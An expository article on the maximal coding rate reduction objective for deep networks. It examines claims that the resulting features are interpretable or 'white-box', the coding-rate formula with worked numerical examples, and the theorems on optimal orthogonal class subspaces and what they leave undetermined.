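# Coding-Rate Reduction and the Interpretability of Deep Network Features

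## The claim that a training objective can make features interpretable

Coding-rate reduction is a training objective for neural networks. It scores how the vectors that a network computes from its inputs are arranged. Its designers intend the best score to go to an arrangement in which each class of data fills its own flat region, at right angles to the regions of the other classes. Yi Ma, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Hong Kong, has developed it with a changing group of collaborators since 2020, under the full name maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²). They have also derived whole network architectures from the objective. They describe the resulting features as more interpretable than ordinary ones, and the architectures as "white-box". Both terms have several meanings, so evidence that a network is interpretable or white-box in one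 sense doesn't establish that it is in another.

### From an image to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The network's layers transform this list step by step into another, usually shorter list called the feature vector, or representation. The last step turns the feature vector into a label. Usually, each class has its own list of weights, and the classifier computes a score for the class by multiplying each entry of the feature vector by the matching weight and adding up the products. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the most probable class becomes the label. In symbols, the path from input to feature vector to label is x → z → y.

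The standard training loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. A cat photograph that gets a probability of 0.9 for "cat" adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one that gets 0.1 adds about 2.3. Nothing else enters the loss, so the feature vectors affect it only through these probabilities. One can rotate, stretch or shear all the feature vectors with an invertible matrix and keep every score unchanged by adjusting the class weights to compensate.

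This freedom is why the features have been called opaque. In *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, the paper that introduced MCR², Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) criticized cross-entropy on two grounds. First, it trains a network only to predict the labels, even when they are wrong, and deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels. Second, it leaves unclear how far the features capture the structure in the data that makes classification possible. Yu and colleagues proposed scoring the features directly and using the labels only as side information about which vectors belong together.

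When training with cross-entropy continues long enough, researchers often observe neural collapse: the features of each class contract to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal angles. Where this happens, the features have a very exact geometry, so the complaint that their geometry is unknown mostly fails. In the group's later textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) therefore raise a different objection, that collapse reduces a class to one code word and discards all other information about it. To tell an apple from an orange, they write, we care about shape and leaves as well as colour, and they want features to "reveal all possible causes of why one class is different" from the others.

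### Subspaces, right angles and principal components

A feature vector with three entries can be pictured as an arrow from the corner of a room, where the floor meets two walls. The floor, extended without end, is a subspace, which is a flat set of vectors that passes through the starting point. Its dimension is two because two numbers fix a position on it. The upright edge where the walls meet, also extended without end, is a subspace of dimension one. Every arrow along that edge is perpendicular to every arrow on the floor, so the edge and the floor are orthogonal subspaces. The two walls meet at a right angle but are not orthogonal subspaces, because an arrow along their shared edge lies in both. Two vectors are perpendicular if the products of their matching entries sum to zero.

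Suppose a network places the feature vectors of all dog photographs on the floor of a room and those of all cat photographs along the vertical edge at one corner. A new photograph can then take the label of the subspace closest to its feature vector. Dogs can still differ from one another in two independent ways, and cats in one. Real feature spaces have more dimensions, but the number is still limited. In 128 dimensions, ten classes can each have a mutually orthogonal subspace of dimension 12, but not of dimension 13, because that would require 130 dimensions.

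Principal components describe how points spread within such a region. If the dog vectors form a long oval on the floor, the first principal component points along the oval's length, where the spread is greatest. The second is the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to the first. A few components often account for nearly all the spread, and the number needed to do so is a practical measure of dimension.

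Photographs of one class do not form a flat region as raw pixels. The group assumes that they lie near a curved surface of low dimension, which the network has to flatten. *ReduNet* (Chan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates of at most 15 dimensions for the handwritten digits in MNIST, about 35 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and about 40 for ImageNet, all far below the number of pixels. Because the network has to flatten a curved surface, Yu and colleagues call their subspaces nonlinear "generalized principal components" of the data.

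### What the group claims

The group uses three criteria for a good representation. The features of each class should lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the subspaces of different classes should be as close to orthogonal as possible, and each subspace should have as many dimensions as the other two criteria allow. MCR² combines these criteria into one number, the coding rate of all the features minus the average coding rate within classes. A coding rate is roughly the number of bits needed to store a vector to a fixed precision.

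The claim was worded more strongly as the work progressed. In 2020 the aim was to learn "explicitly meaningful" representations, in response to a "lack of interpretability" in deep learning. A year later Chan and colleagues built ReduNet, a network whose layers are steps in maximising the objective, and wrote that all its components have "precise optimization, statistical, and geometric interpretation". In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) derived CRATE, a transformer-like network, from a related objective and called it "mathematically fully interpretable". They call a network white-box when "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood", by which they mean that each layer approximates a small improvement in a stated objective.

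It helps to keep three senses of "white-box" apart:

- **Known objective.** We can state what training optimises. A network trained with cross-entropy meets this standard too. What MCR² adds is that the stated quantity concerns the geometry of the features and not only the labels.
- **Known layer function.** We can state what each layer does towards the objective. This is the sense in the group's definition.
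- **Humanly readable.** A person can look at a feature or a layer and state what property of the input it stands for. The definition does not require this.

Buchanan and colleagues distinguish between interpretable features and an interpretable network. They write that when an ordinary network, such as the widely used ResNet, is trained on MCR², its features are "now more interpretable" but "the network itself is still not", since nobody derived its layers from the objective. They distinguish less clearly between a known layer function and a readable one, and "mathematically fully interpretable" could easily be taken to mean both.

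### Built-in and post-hoc explanation, faithful and plausible

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the standard account of what "interpretability" can mean, and argues that any claim about it must fix a specific definition. It distinguishes transparency, an understanding of the mechanism itself, from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model after training. Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for patients with blood pressure above some value. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether we can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Nobody could simulate a large coding-rate network by hand.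 The group's claim comes closest to decomposability, but of an unusual kind, because "this step raises the coding rate" explains a layer without mentioning anything in a photograph.

The best-known argument for building interpretability into a model comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin criticizes the practice of explaining an opaque model by fitting a second model to imitate it. The second model can match nearly all of the original's predictions while relying on different properties of the input. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the data, an imitation that uses race may make almost the same predictions but misrepresent how the original makes them. Rudin argues that a model that is interpretable from the start supplies its own explanations, which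 are faithful to what it computes. She adds that interpretability depends on the domain, and that the constraint on the model should make it useful to someone or reflect known structure in the problem. Orthogonal subspaces are a constraint, but the group would have to show that they are useful to a radiologist or a judge.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined the terms that most later work uses. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. They also argued that models like Rudin's still need testing, because inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example was attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs parts of its input. Some researchers had treated attention weights as built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on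 their faithfulness.

Rudin's imitation model shows that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still be unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also look wrong. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, describes a classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to separate sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background describes this flawed classifier correctly, even though it looks wrong to anyone who expects it to highlight a tumour.

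Current usage keeps the distinction and has made it more demanding. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. They prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains when only the highlighted part of the input is kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when that part is removed. If a photograph contains two cues and either is enough for the label, an explanation that highlights only one scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Researchers therefore have to state what an explanation means before they can test whether it is faithful.

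*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if its variables take part in the computation and it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them. It is semantically faithful if the human description of each variable is accurate and the variables together account for enough of the prediction. A variable labeled "sports" may also carry information about gender, in which case the label is misleading even though the predicted effect of changing the variable is right. Class subspaces partly satisfy causal faithfulness, at least for the last step, because the classifier computes the class label from the feature vector. But their geometry does not provide an accurate description in words.

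### Five claims to test separately

The statement that coding-rate reduction makes networks interpretable contains at least five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The optima are orthogonal subspaces.** This is a matter of mathematical proof, under assumptions that have to be stated.
2. **Trained networks reach them.** One has to measure the features of actual networks, on new data as well as on the training data.
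3. **Each layer performs a known optimisation step.** This applies only to networks derived from the objective, such as ReduNet and CRATE. The test is whether each layer does to its input what the derivation promises.
4. **People can read the features.** Readers have to attach descriptions to features, agree on them, and use them to predict how the network will represent further inputs of the same kind.
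5. **The geometry is a faithful account of classification.** One has to change the input and see whether the label responds as the account predicts.

An example adapted from *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first four could hold while the last fails. A network is trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. It maps all water backgrounds to one direction and all land backgrounds to a perpendicular one, without using the birds themselves. In a simplified two-class model, Zhou and colleagues prove that features of this kind attain the maximum of the objective, as features based on the birds would. So the optimum is orthogonal and the network has reached it. Suppose also that each layer carries out its step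 as derived. Readers who look through the photographs along the first direction see only waterbirds. They agree on the description "waterbird", and it correctly predicts where further photographs of the same sort will fall.

Then someone photographs a duck on a lawn. The readers' account predicts "waterbird", and the network's answer is "landbird".

Readers could not have learned from the training photographs that the feature should be called "water", because that description and the one they chose pick out exactly the same images. Telling the two apart requires changing the input by putting a new background behind the same bird. The geometric account is correct for the step from z to y, since the duck's feature vector did lie in the landbird subspace and got its label for that reason. It does not cover the step from x to z, where the lawn affected the feature vector.

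## How coding rate measures the geometry of features

A training objective that rewards features for lying on separate subspaces needs a measure of how much room a set of vectors takes up. The measure must be computable from a finite sample and stay meaningful when the vectors lie on a low-dimensional surface inside a much higher-dimensional space. Entropy, the usual measure of spread in information theory, does not stay meaningful in that case.

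### Why entropy fails on thin subspaces

The differential entropy of a continuous quantity spread uniformly over a region is the logarithm of the region's volume. A strip one unit long and a thousandth of a unit wide has an entropy of about −6.9 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). As the strip narrows to a line, its entropy falls to minus infinity. Every subspace with fewer dimensions than the full space has zero volume, so a line and a ten-dimensional subspace of a 128-dimensional feature space both have an entropy of minus infinity. Differential entropy therefore cannot distinguish between them, as the objective must.

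Counting dimensions does not help either, because a finite sample is a set of isolated points and has dimension zero. Buchanan and colleagues also point out a problem of precision. A variable that equals e or π with equal probability has an entropy of one bit, but writing out either number exactly would take infinitely many digits.

Accepting approximations avoids this problem. The rate distortion is the smallest average number of bits per vector that lets a decoder recover the vectors with a mean squared error of at most ε², where ε is a chosen coding precision. It is finite on thin subspaces, but it has no known closed formula for most distributions. Gaussian distributions, the bell curve and its versions in many dimensions, are an exception.

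### Counting balls

The formula in MCR² is older than the objective. Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006), in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, derived it in a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. In the notation of the later work, the coding rate of a set of features is

R(Z) = ½ log det( I + (d / (m ε²)) Z Zᵀ ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

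- Z is a table of numbers with m columns. Each column is one feature vector with d entries.
- Z Zᵀ is a d-by-d table. Divided by m, it holds the average product of every pair of entries. Its eigenvectors are the main directions of the features, as in principal component analysis but without subtracting the mean, and its eigenvalues are the mean squared extents along those directions.
- ε² is the permitted squared error per vector. Shared equally among d entries, it allows ε²/d for each, so the factor d/ε² expresses the extent of the features in units of the permitted error.
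- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- det is the determinant, which equals the product of a matrix's eigenvalues.
- log is the logarithm, to base 2 for bits or to base e for nats.

Ma and colleagues explain the formula by counting how many small balls fit in a region. They add random noise with variance ε²/d to each entry of every feature vector. The noisy vectors fill a region whose volume is proportional to the square root of det((ε²/d) I + Z Zᵀ/m). The noise around a single vector fills a small ball whose volume is proportional to the square root of det((ε²/d) I). Dividing the first volume by the second gives the approximate number of balls that fit in the region. If we number the balls, we can store each vector as the number of the ball it falls in, which takes 8 bits if there are 256 balls. R(Z) is the logarithm of the ratio of the volumes, and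 the ½ in front comes from the square roots.

Writing λ₁, …, λ_d for the eigenvalues of Z Zᵀ/m turns the same formula into a sum over directions:

R(Z) = ½ Σ log(1 + d λᵢ/ε²).

A direction in which the features do not extend has λ = 0 and adds log 1 = 0 to the sum, so the formula avoids the minus infinity. In the picture of the balls, the blur has thickened the sheet of features to one ball's width in that direction, so the direction does not increase the number of balls. Rotating all the features together leaves the rate unchanged because it does not change the eigenvalues.

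Ma and colleagues used the rate to sort unlabelled points into groups. Their algorithm starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most shortens the total code, stopping when no merger would shorten it. The total includes the bits that record which group each point belongs to. On noisy samples from a plane and two lines in three dimensions, the algorithm put 96.6% of points in the right group. Expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures of distributions, grouped 39.3% correctly from random initialization. The user still had to set the precision ε.

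In that work, the vectors are fixed and the algorithm searches for the grouping. Yu and colleagues reversed this for supervised training, where the labels determine the grouping and training moves the vectors.

### The rate within classes and the difference

Suppose class j has m_j feature vectors, collected in a table Z_j. The within-class rate applies the same formula to each class separately and averages the results, weighting each class by its share of the data:

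Rᶜ(Z) = Σⱼ (m_j/m) · ½ log det( I + (d / (m_j ε²)) Z_j Z_jᵀ ).

The objective is the difference ΔR = R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z). Training raises the expansion term, R(Z), and lowers the compression term, Rᶜ(Z). The difference is never negative, because the log-determinant is concave, and it is zero when Z_j Z_jᵀ/m_j is the same for every class. Since both rates are logarithms, their difference measures a ratio of ball counts. Yu and colleagues illustrate it a little loosely as the number of balls that fit into the whole space but lie outside the class subspaces.

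### Two classes in a plane

The table lists the two terms, in nats, for four arrangements of two-dimensional features. Every feature has length one, and the two classes are of equal size. Yu and colleagues used ε² = 0.5 in their experiments, and the same value here gives d/ε² = 4.

| Arrangement of the two classes | R | Rᶜ | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both along the same direction | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0 |
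| Each along one direction, 60 degrees apart | 1.040 | 0.805 | 0.235 |
| Each along one direction, perpendicular | 1.099 | 0.805 | 0.294 |
| Both spread evenly over the plane | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

In the first three rows, each class lies along a single direction, with one eigenvalue of 1 and one of 0. The within-class rate is therefore always ½ ln(1 + 4) = 0.805, and only the expansion term R changes. When the classes share a direction, R equals the within-class rate, so ΔR = 0. At 60 degrees, the eigenvalues of the whole set are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives R = ½ ln(4 × 2) and ΔR = ½ ln 1.6. At 90 degrees, both eigenvalues are 0.5, which gives R = ½ ln(3 × 3) and ΔR = ½ ln 1.8. Zhou and colleagues prove that this is the highest ΔR possible for two balanced classes of unit vectors in a plane.

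The last row shows why the objective needs the compression term. The whole set is as spread out as it can be, so R is at its maximum, but each class is just as spread out. An objective made of R alone would score this useless arrangement as highly as the perpendicular one.

For any angle θ between the two directions, ΔR = ½ ln((9 − 4 cos²θ)/5). ΔR levels off as θ approaches 90 degrees. At 80 degrees it is 0.287, or 98% of the maximum, so a near-optimal ΔR does not guarantee that the classes are close to perpendicular.

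The formula gives zero again at 180 degrees. A linear classifier can perfectly separate two classes that sit at opposite points, but ΔR is the same as if they coincided. Z Zᵀ does not change when a vector in Z switches sign, so the objective depends on which line a class lies along, but not on which side of the origin it is.

### Feature length and coding precision

All these comparisons assume vectors of equal length. Doubling the length of the features that are 60 degrees apart raises ΔR from 0.235 to 0.671, more than twice the score of the perpendicular features of length one. An unconstrained network could therefore keep raising the objective by lengthening its features without improving their angles. Yu and colleagues prevent this by either putting every feature vector on the unit sphere or requiring the squared lengths within each class to average one. Buchanan and colleagues also describe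 a version that drops the constraint and subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared lengths.

Precision has a similar effect, because the formula depends on length and ε only through their ratio. Suppose a class lies along one direction but has a slight sideways spread with a mean square of 0.01. At ε² = 0.5, the sideways direction adds ½ ln(1.04), about 0.02 nats, to the rate of that class. At ε² = 0.005, it adds ½ ln 5, about 0.80 nats. The same class therefore counts as a line at the coarse setting and as two-dimensional at the fine one, so any claim about how many dimensions a class occupies under this objective is incomplete without the value of ε.

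### Related objectives

The coding rate of the whole minus the average rate of its parts has the same form as information gain, which decision-tree algorithms use to choose each split. Information gain is the entropy of a variable minus the entropy that remains once an attribute is known, and it equals the mutual information between the variable and the attribute. Yu and colleagues present MCR² as a generalization of information gain, with coding rates in place of entropies. Buchanan and colleagues write that ΔR can "to a large extent" be viewed as a computable version of the mutual information between features and labels.

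ΔR is better understood as a geometric score than as an amount of information about the label. For two balanced classes, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, whenever the features identify the class with certainty, whether the angle between the classes is 1, 60 or 90 degrees. ΔR, however, changes with the angle. It can also far exceed the information that features could carry about the label. In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues used ten classes and 128-dimensional features, again with ε² = 0.5. If each class lay along its own perpendicular direction, ΔR would be 13.6 nats, but features can carry at most ln 10, about 2.3 nats, about which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to. The excess arises because R treats the whole set as one cloud and counts the empty space between the class subspaces as if features filled it.

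Unlike MCR², the information bottleneck rewards a network for discarding information that does not help predict the label. Proposed in 2015 as a hypothesis about what deep networks learn, it can also serve as an objective: maximise I(z; y) − β I(x; z), where I is mutual information and β is a positive weight. The first term rewards features z that predict the label y, and the second penalises whatever else they retain about the input x. If coat colour does not help to tell cats from dogs, the objective improves when the network discards it. Chan and colleagues object that such minimal features may transfer badly to other tasks and may suffer more from wrong labels. They add that mutual information is hard to estimate from finite samples of data on thin subspaces, a difficulty that the coding rate avoids.

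Under MCR², a class can score higher when its features vary in more directions, so a network may raise its score by preserving differences in coat colour. But the formula does not include the input, so variation in lighting would raise the score just as much if it spread the features in the same way.

The loss most similar to MCR² is orthogonal low-rank embedding (OLE), which *OLÉ* (Lezama, Qiu and colleagues, 2017) proposed three years earlier. It also aims for orthogonal class subspaces, but measures spread by the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm of a table of features Z is the sum of its singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Z Zᵀ. The loss is the sum of the classes' nuclear norms minus the nuclear norm of the whole set, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the class subspaces are orthogonal. Setting every feature to zero would also give zero, so OLE puts a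 floor under each class's nuclear norm, below which shrinking the features no longer reduces the loss.

OLE is zero for orthogonal classes of any dimension, but ΔR can increase with their dimension. In the 128-dimensional example, ΔR rises from 13.6 to 49.9 nats if each of the ten classes spreads evenly over 12 dimensions of its own instead of lying along one direction. This preference for more dimensions is the main thing MCR² adds, and Yu and colleagues prove a general version of it.

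They also say that OLE typically produces one-dimensional classes in practice. Lezama and colleagues found that the angles between features of the same class were nearly zero, but their experiments combined OLE with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. OLE's own minimum does not require one-dimensional classes, so the cross-entropy loss may have caused some of the collapse.

### How accurate the formula is

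The coding rate approximates the rate distortion of a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Z Zᵀ/m, where Z holds the features. Real features need not be Gaussian, and features of length one cannot be exactly Gaussian. This matters little for a single rate, because a Gaussian takes the most bits to store among distributions with the same covariance, so the formula errs toward overestimating the rate. Ma and colleagues also derived the formula as an upper bound for any finite set of vectors that span a subspace. But ΔR is the difference between two such upper bounds, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference in rates.

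Even for Gaussian data, the log-determinant formula is a good approximation only when ε is small. *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the exact Gaussian rate. The exact calculation uses a rule known as water-filling, which allots the same error to every direction but leaves out of the code any direction whose variance is smaller than that share. Once the permitted error equals the total mean square of the data, the exact rate is zero, because the decoder can guess the mean every time. The log-determinant formula is still above zero at that point. For unit vectors, the exact rate reaches zero at ε² = 1, where the formula would still give the perpendicular classes in the plane a ΔR of 0.144.

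The setting ε² = 0.5 is near that limit. For the perpendicular arrangement, the formula gives 1.099 for the whole and 0.805 for each class, while the exact Gaussian rates are 0.693 and 0.347. The difference between the whole and class rates is 0.294 by the formula and 0.347 exactly, so much of the error cancels, and the perpendicular arrangement still has a larger difference than the one at 60 degrees. The gap between the formula and the exact rate widens with more dimensions. For a class spread evenly over 12 of 128 dimensions, the formula gives 18.6 nats and the exact Gaussian rate is 4.2.

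Huang and colleagues correct the formula by replacing I with αI, with α between 0 and 1 chosen so that the rate reaches zero where the exact rate does. For one class in the plane, this changes the estimate from 0.805 to 0.302, much closer to the exact 0.347. Their error bounds are tight when the data spread about equally in all directions. On thin subspaces the lower bound goes to minus infinity and guarantees nothing, although in ten-dimensional simulations the corrected formula was closer to the exact rate than the original at every rank from one to nine. The corrected formula was no longer accurate on the 784 raw pixels of the MNIST digits, but reducing the images to 23 principal components cut its largest error by 98.9%.

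Huang and colleagues also obtained higher accuracy from a version of ReduNet built on the corrected formula, so the choice of approximation can affect a network's performance. Proofs about which features maximise the original ΔR still hold, because they concern the log-determinant expression itself and do not depend on whether it gives the right number of bits.

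## What the optimal features look like and what they leave undetermined

The proofs about optimal features treat every entry of the feature table Z as freely chosen, as if the network could send any input to any vector. In a real network, training changes the feature vectors by adjusting the weights. Under the free-feature assumption, the maximisers of ΔR have an exact description, which fixes how the classes lie relative to each other but very little about the arrangement inside a class.

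### The theorem

Yu and colleagues published the first result together with the objective itself. They fix the labels, require the squared lengths within each class to average one, and set a limit d_j on the number of dimensions that class j may occupy (the rank of Z_j). The theorem has two further conditions:

- The limits d_j add up to at most d, the dimension of the feature space.
- The precision is fine enough that ε⁴ < (m_j/m)(d/d_j)² for every class, where m_j/m is the class's share of the data.

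Yu and colleagues then conclude that any features that maximise ΔR have these properties:

- Features from different classes are perpendicular.
- Each class uses all d_j of its dimensions.
- The singular values of each class, which measure how far it extends along its main directions, are all equal, except that the smallest may be lower than the rest.

Their main experiment, with ten classes of equal size, meets both conditions if the limit is 12 dimensions per class, because the limits add up to 120 of the 128 dimensions and ε⁴ = 0.25 is far below the bound of 11.4. It would not meet both if each class needed about 35 dimensions, the estimate for CIFAR-10 images, because ten classes would need 350. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal subspaces may not be orthogonal when there are too few dimensions, although in their experiments the subspaces still tended to be as far apart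 as possible.

Yu and colleagues also computed the objective for simulated features of ten classes in 128 dimensions. With perpendicular subspaces, ΔR rose from 20.7 at one dimension per class to 116.6 at twelve. These values are consistent with a precision of ε² = 0.1, finer than the one used in training. With twelve-dimensional subspaces that were not perpendicular, ΔR was only 74.2. With more dimensions than the space could hold at right angles, ΔR rose to 81.2 at 30 dimensions per class, then fell to 70.3 at 50.

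### Why perpendicular classes score highest

Turning a whole class as a rigid body leaves its coding rate unchanged, so the compression term Rᶜ is the same whichever way the classes point. Only the expansion term R depends on the angles between them. An inequality for determinants limits how large R can be:

log det(I + αZZᵀ) ≤ Σⱼ log det(I + αZ_jZ_jᵀ), where α = d/(mε²).

The two sides are equal exactly when features from different classes are perpendicular, for the same reason that a parallelogram with given side lengths has the largest area when its sides meet at a right angle. In the earlier example of two classes in a plane, the determinant on the left is 3 × 3 − (2 cos θ)². The angle θ appears only in the subtracted term, which is zero at 90 degrees.

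If the space has enough dimensions, an optimal arrangement places the classes in perpendicular subspaces. If two classes were at any other angle, one could rotate each class rigidly into its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, which would raise R without changing Rᶜ.

### Why each class spreads evenly

Once the classes are perpendicular, each direction makes its own contribution to ΔR. If a class has a share p of the data and a mean squared extent s along some direction, that direction adds

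½ log(1 + dps/ε²) − (p/2) log(1 + ds/ε²).

For very small s, the two terms nearly cancel, so a slight spread in a new direction produces almost no gain. The gain from each further unit of spread then increases until s reaches ε²/(d√p), and decreases after that. Because the squared lengths average one, the values of s for a class must add up to one. Where returns diminish, it is best to divide this total equally among the directions in use. In the main experiment, returns begin to diminish at s = 0.012, and an equal division among 12 directions gives each 0.083.

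The precision condition ensures that an equal division lies in the range of diminishing returns, but this does not quite guarantee that a class uses all its dimensions. For example, with two equal classes in four dimensions, each allowed two dimensions, setting ε² = 1.4 gives ε⁴ = 1.96, just under the bound of 2. Yet ΔR is higher when each class lies on a single line (0.212 nats) than when each fills its two dimensions (0.191 nats). The proof rules out unused dimensions with an optimality condition whose sign is correct for a minimum, not a maximum. In their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues multiply the bound by an unspecified constant, which allows for a stricter requirement. The result about right angles does not rely on the faulty step. The main experiment is also far from the range where this problem occurs, since twelve dimensions per class give 49.9 nats and eleven give 48.6.

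### Where gradient ascent can stop

Gradient ascent changes the features in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. It could come to rest at an arrangement that is worse than the best one, and the theorem of 2020 does not cover such arrangements. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, classified all the points at which the gradient is zero. They studied the penalised version of the objective, which has no length constraint:

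F(Z) = R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − (λ/2) × (the sum of all squared lengths).

They set no limit on the rank of a class, but λ must be positive and below a bound that shrinks as the largest class takes up more of the data. Under this condition, they prove that Z is a local maximiser (no small change improves it) exactly when the classes lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces and, within each class, all nonzero singular values equal one particular number given by a formula. The smallest singular value is therefore no longer an exception.

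Every other point with zero gradient is a strict saddle, which has at least one direction in which the score curves upward, as a mountain pass does towards the peaks on either side. The proof shows that such a direction exists if two classes are not perpendicular. If all classes are perpendicular, each nonzero singular value can take only one of two values, and the point is a saddle if the smaller value occurs even once. In one test problem, the two values for a class of 30 samples are 2.81 and 0.07. Earlier work in optimisation had shown that gradient methods with a random start almost never get stuck at strict saddles, so gradient ascent on free features should end at perpendicular subspaces.

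The orthogonal subspaces at a local maximiser can have any ranks, including zero, whose sum is no larger than the number of dimensions or of samples. Setting every feature vector to zero therefore also gives a local maximiser. Near zero, R and Rᶜ cancel and only the penalty remains, so any small movement lowers the score. For the same reason, a class that occupies three dimensions can be stuck there when ten would be better, because the first small spread in a fourth direction increases the penalty more than it increases R − Rᶜ. Wang and colleagues describe every local maximiser as discriminative, but this is true only of classes that have kept at least one dimension.

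The results also carry over only partly to the original, length-constrained objective. Wang and colleagues prove that the best solutions of the constrained problem are also best solutions of the penalised one if the classes are equal in size, λ has a suitable value and ε is small enough. Their bound on ε shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. For 1,000 samples, ten classes and 128 dimensions, it is about 10⁻²⁸, while Yu and colleagues trained with an ε of about 0.7.

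### How fast it gets there

In the 2024 experiments with free features, gradient ascent approached the optimum at a linear rate, meaning that each step removed at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. The maximisers of this objective form connected ridges, because rotating all the features together doesn't change its value. The usual explanation for a linear rate, an isolated peak that curves downward in every direction, therefore doesn't apply.

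In *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an error bound in place of the missing curvature. They prove that, close enough to the set of local maximisers, the distance from Z to that set is at most a constant times the length of the gradient. In this region, a small gradient therefore guarantees that a maximiser is near. From this bound they derive the linear rate for gradient ascent with a sufficiently small constant step. The result applies only near the maximisers, so it doesn't limit how many steps the features need to get close to one or show which one they approach.

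The 2026 paper also states that the bound does not automatically apply to training a network. A network can produce only some of the possible feature tables, and there may be no small change in the weights that moves the features in a direction that would raise the score. Training then stalls at features that are not optimal. Wang and colleagues give conditions under which the bound does apply. The simplest is that small changes in the weights can move every entry of every training image's feature vector independently. This requires at least as many weights as entries, which is 6.4 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 128 feature dimensions, but having that many weights doesn't guarantee that the condition holds.

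### The same optimum for any labels

The formula for ΔR does not include the images, so the theorem of Yu and colleagues holds for any fixed division of the samples into classes. For example, it holds if one divides photographs of cats and dogs by whether their file numbers are odd or even. The best features for that division also form two orthogonal subspaces, and if the groups are the same sizes as the cat and dog classes, the maximum of ΔR is the same. Orthogonal subspaces and a high ΔR therefore can't show by themselves that the classes correspond to anything in the images.

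Wang and colleagues defend the free-feature assumption in the 2024 paper by arguing that modern networks have enough parameters to approximate any continuous function. This makes it plausible that a network can reach the optimum for meaningful labels, but the same flexibility would let it do so for file numbers. If a network is less flexible, perhaps because similar-looking images are much easier for it to group, then the choice of labels matters, but the theorems no longer describe the network exactly. Yu and colleagues' experiments with randomly corrupted labels suggest that real networks are less flexible in this way, since training compressed mainly the images with correct labels. The theorems don't account for this result because they include neither the network nor the images.

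The free-feature results also don't cover new images, because they only describe a feature matrix with one column per training sample.

### What can change without changing the score

Anyone interpreting the features needs to know how much of an optimal arrangement the objective determines. If two arrangements have the same score, any difference between them comes from something other than the objective, such as the random starting weights, the architecture or the images.

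Rotating the whole feature space can turn an entry of the feature vector into a mixture of all the old entries without changing any coding rate. The objective therefore gives no reason to expect a single entry, or the artificial neuron that computes it, to represent a recognisable property.

The optimum also leaves the axes within each class undetermined. Principal components depend on differences in spread, and at the optimum a class has none, because all its singular values are equal. The oval of dog vectors has become a circle, or a sphere in more dimensions. A program will still return principal components for such a class, but any other set of perpendicular axes in the same subspace would be just as correct. The name "generalized principal components" therefore fits the subspaces but, at the exact optimum, not the individual directions within them. If a trained network's components have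 a clear order, its features depart from the optimum.

Nor does the objective determine which sample of a class gets which position. Suppose that a class of dogs has four photographs, whose features lie at the corners of a square centred on the origin:

| Photograph | First arrangement | After exchanging two photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haired, indoors | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
| Long-haired, outdoors | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
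| Short-haired, indoors | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) |
| Short-haired, outdoors | (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) |

(Dividing every entry by √2 gives the vectors a length of one.) In the first arrangement, the first entry shows coat length and the second shows where the dog is. Rotating the square by 45 degrees mixes both properties into each entry. Swapping the two outdoor photographs makes the features even harder to interpret, because the first entry is then positive for one long-haired and one short-haired dog and represents neither property. All these arrangements have the same ΔR, since Z_jZ_jᵀ is a sum over the samples and does not depend on their order. This independence from order holds for any features, optimal or not. The objective can reward variety within a class, but it has no term that makes similar photographs lie close together.

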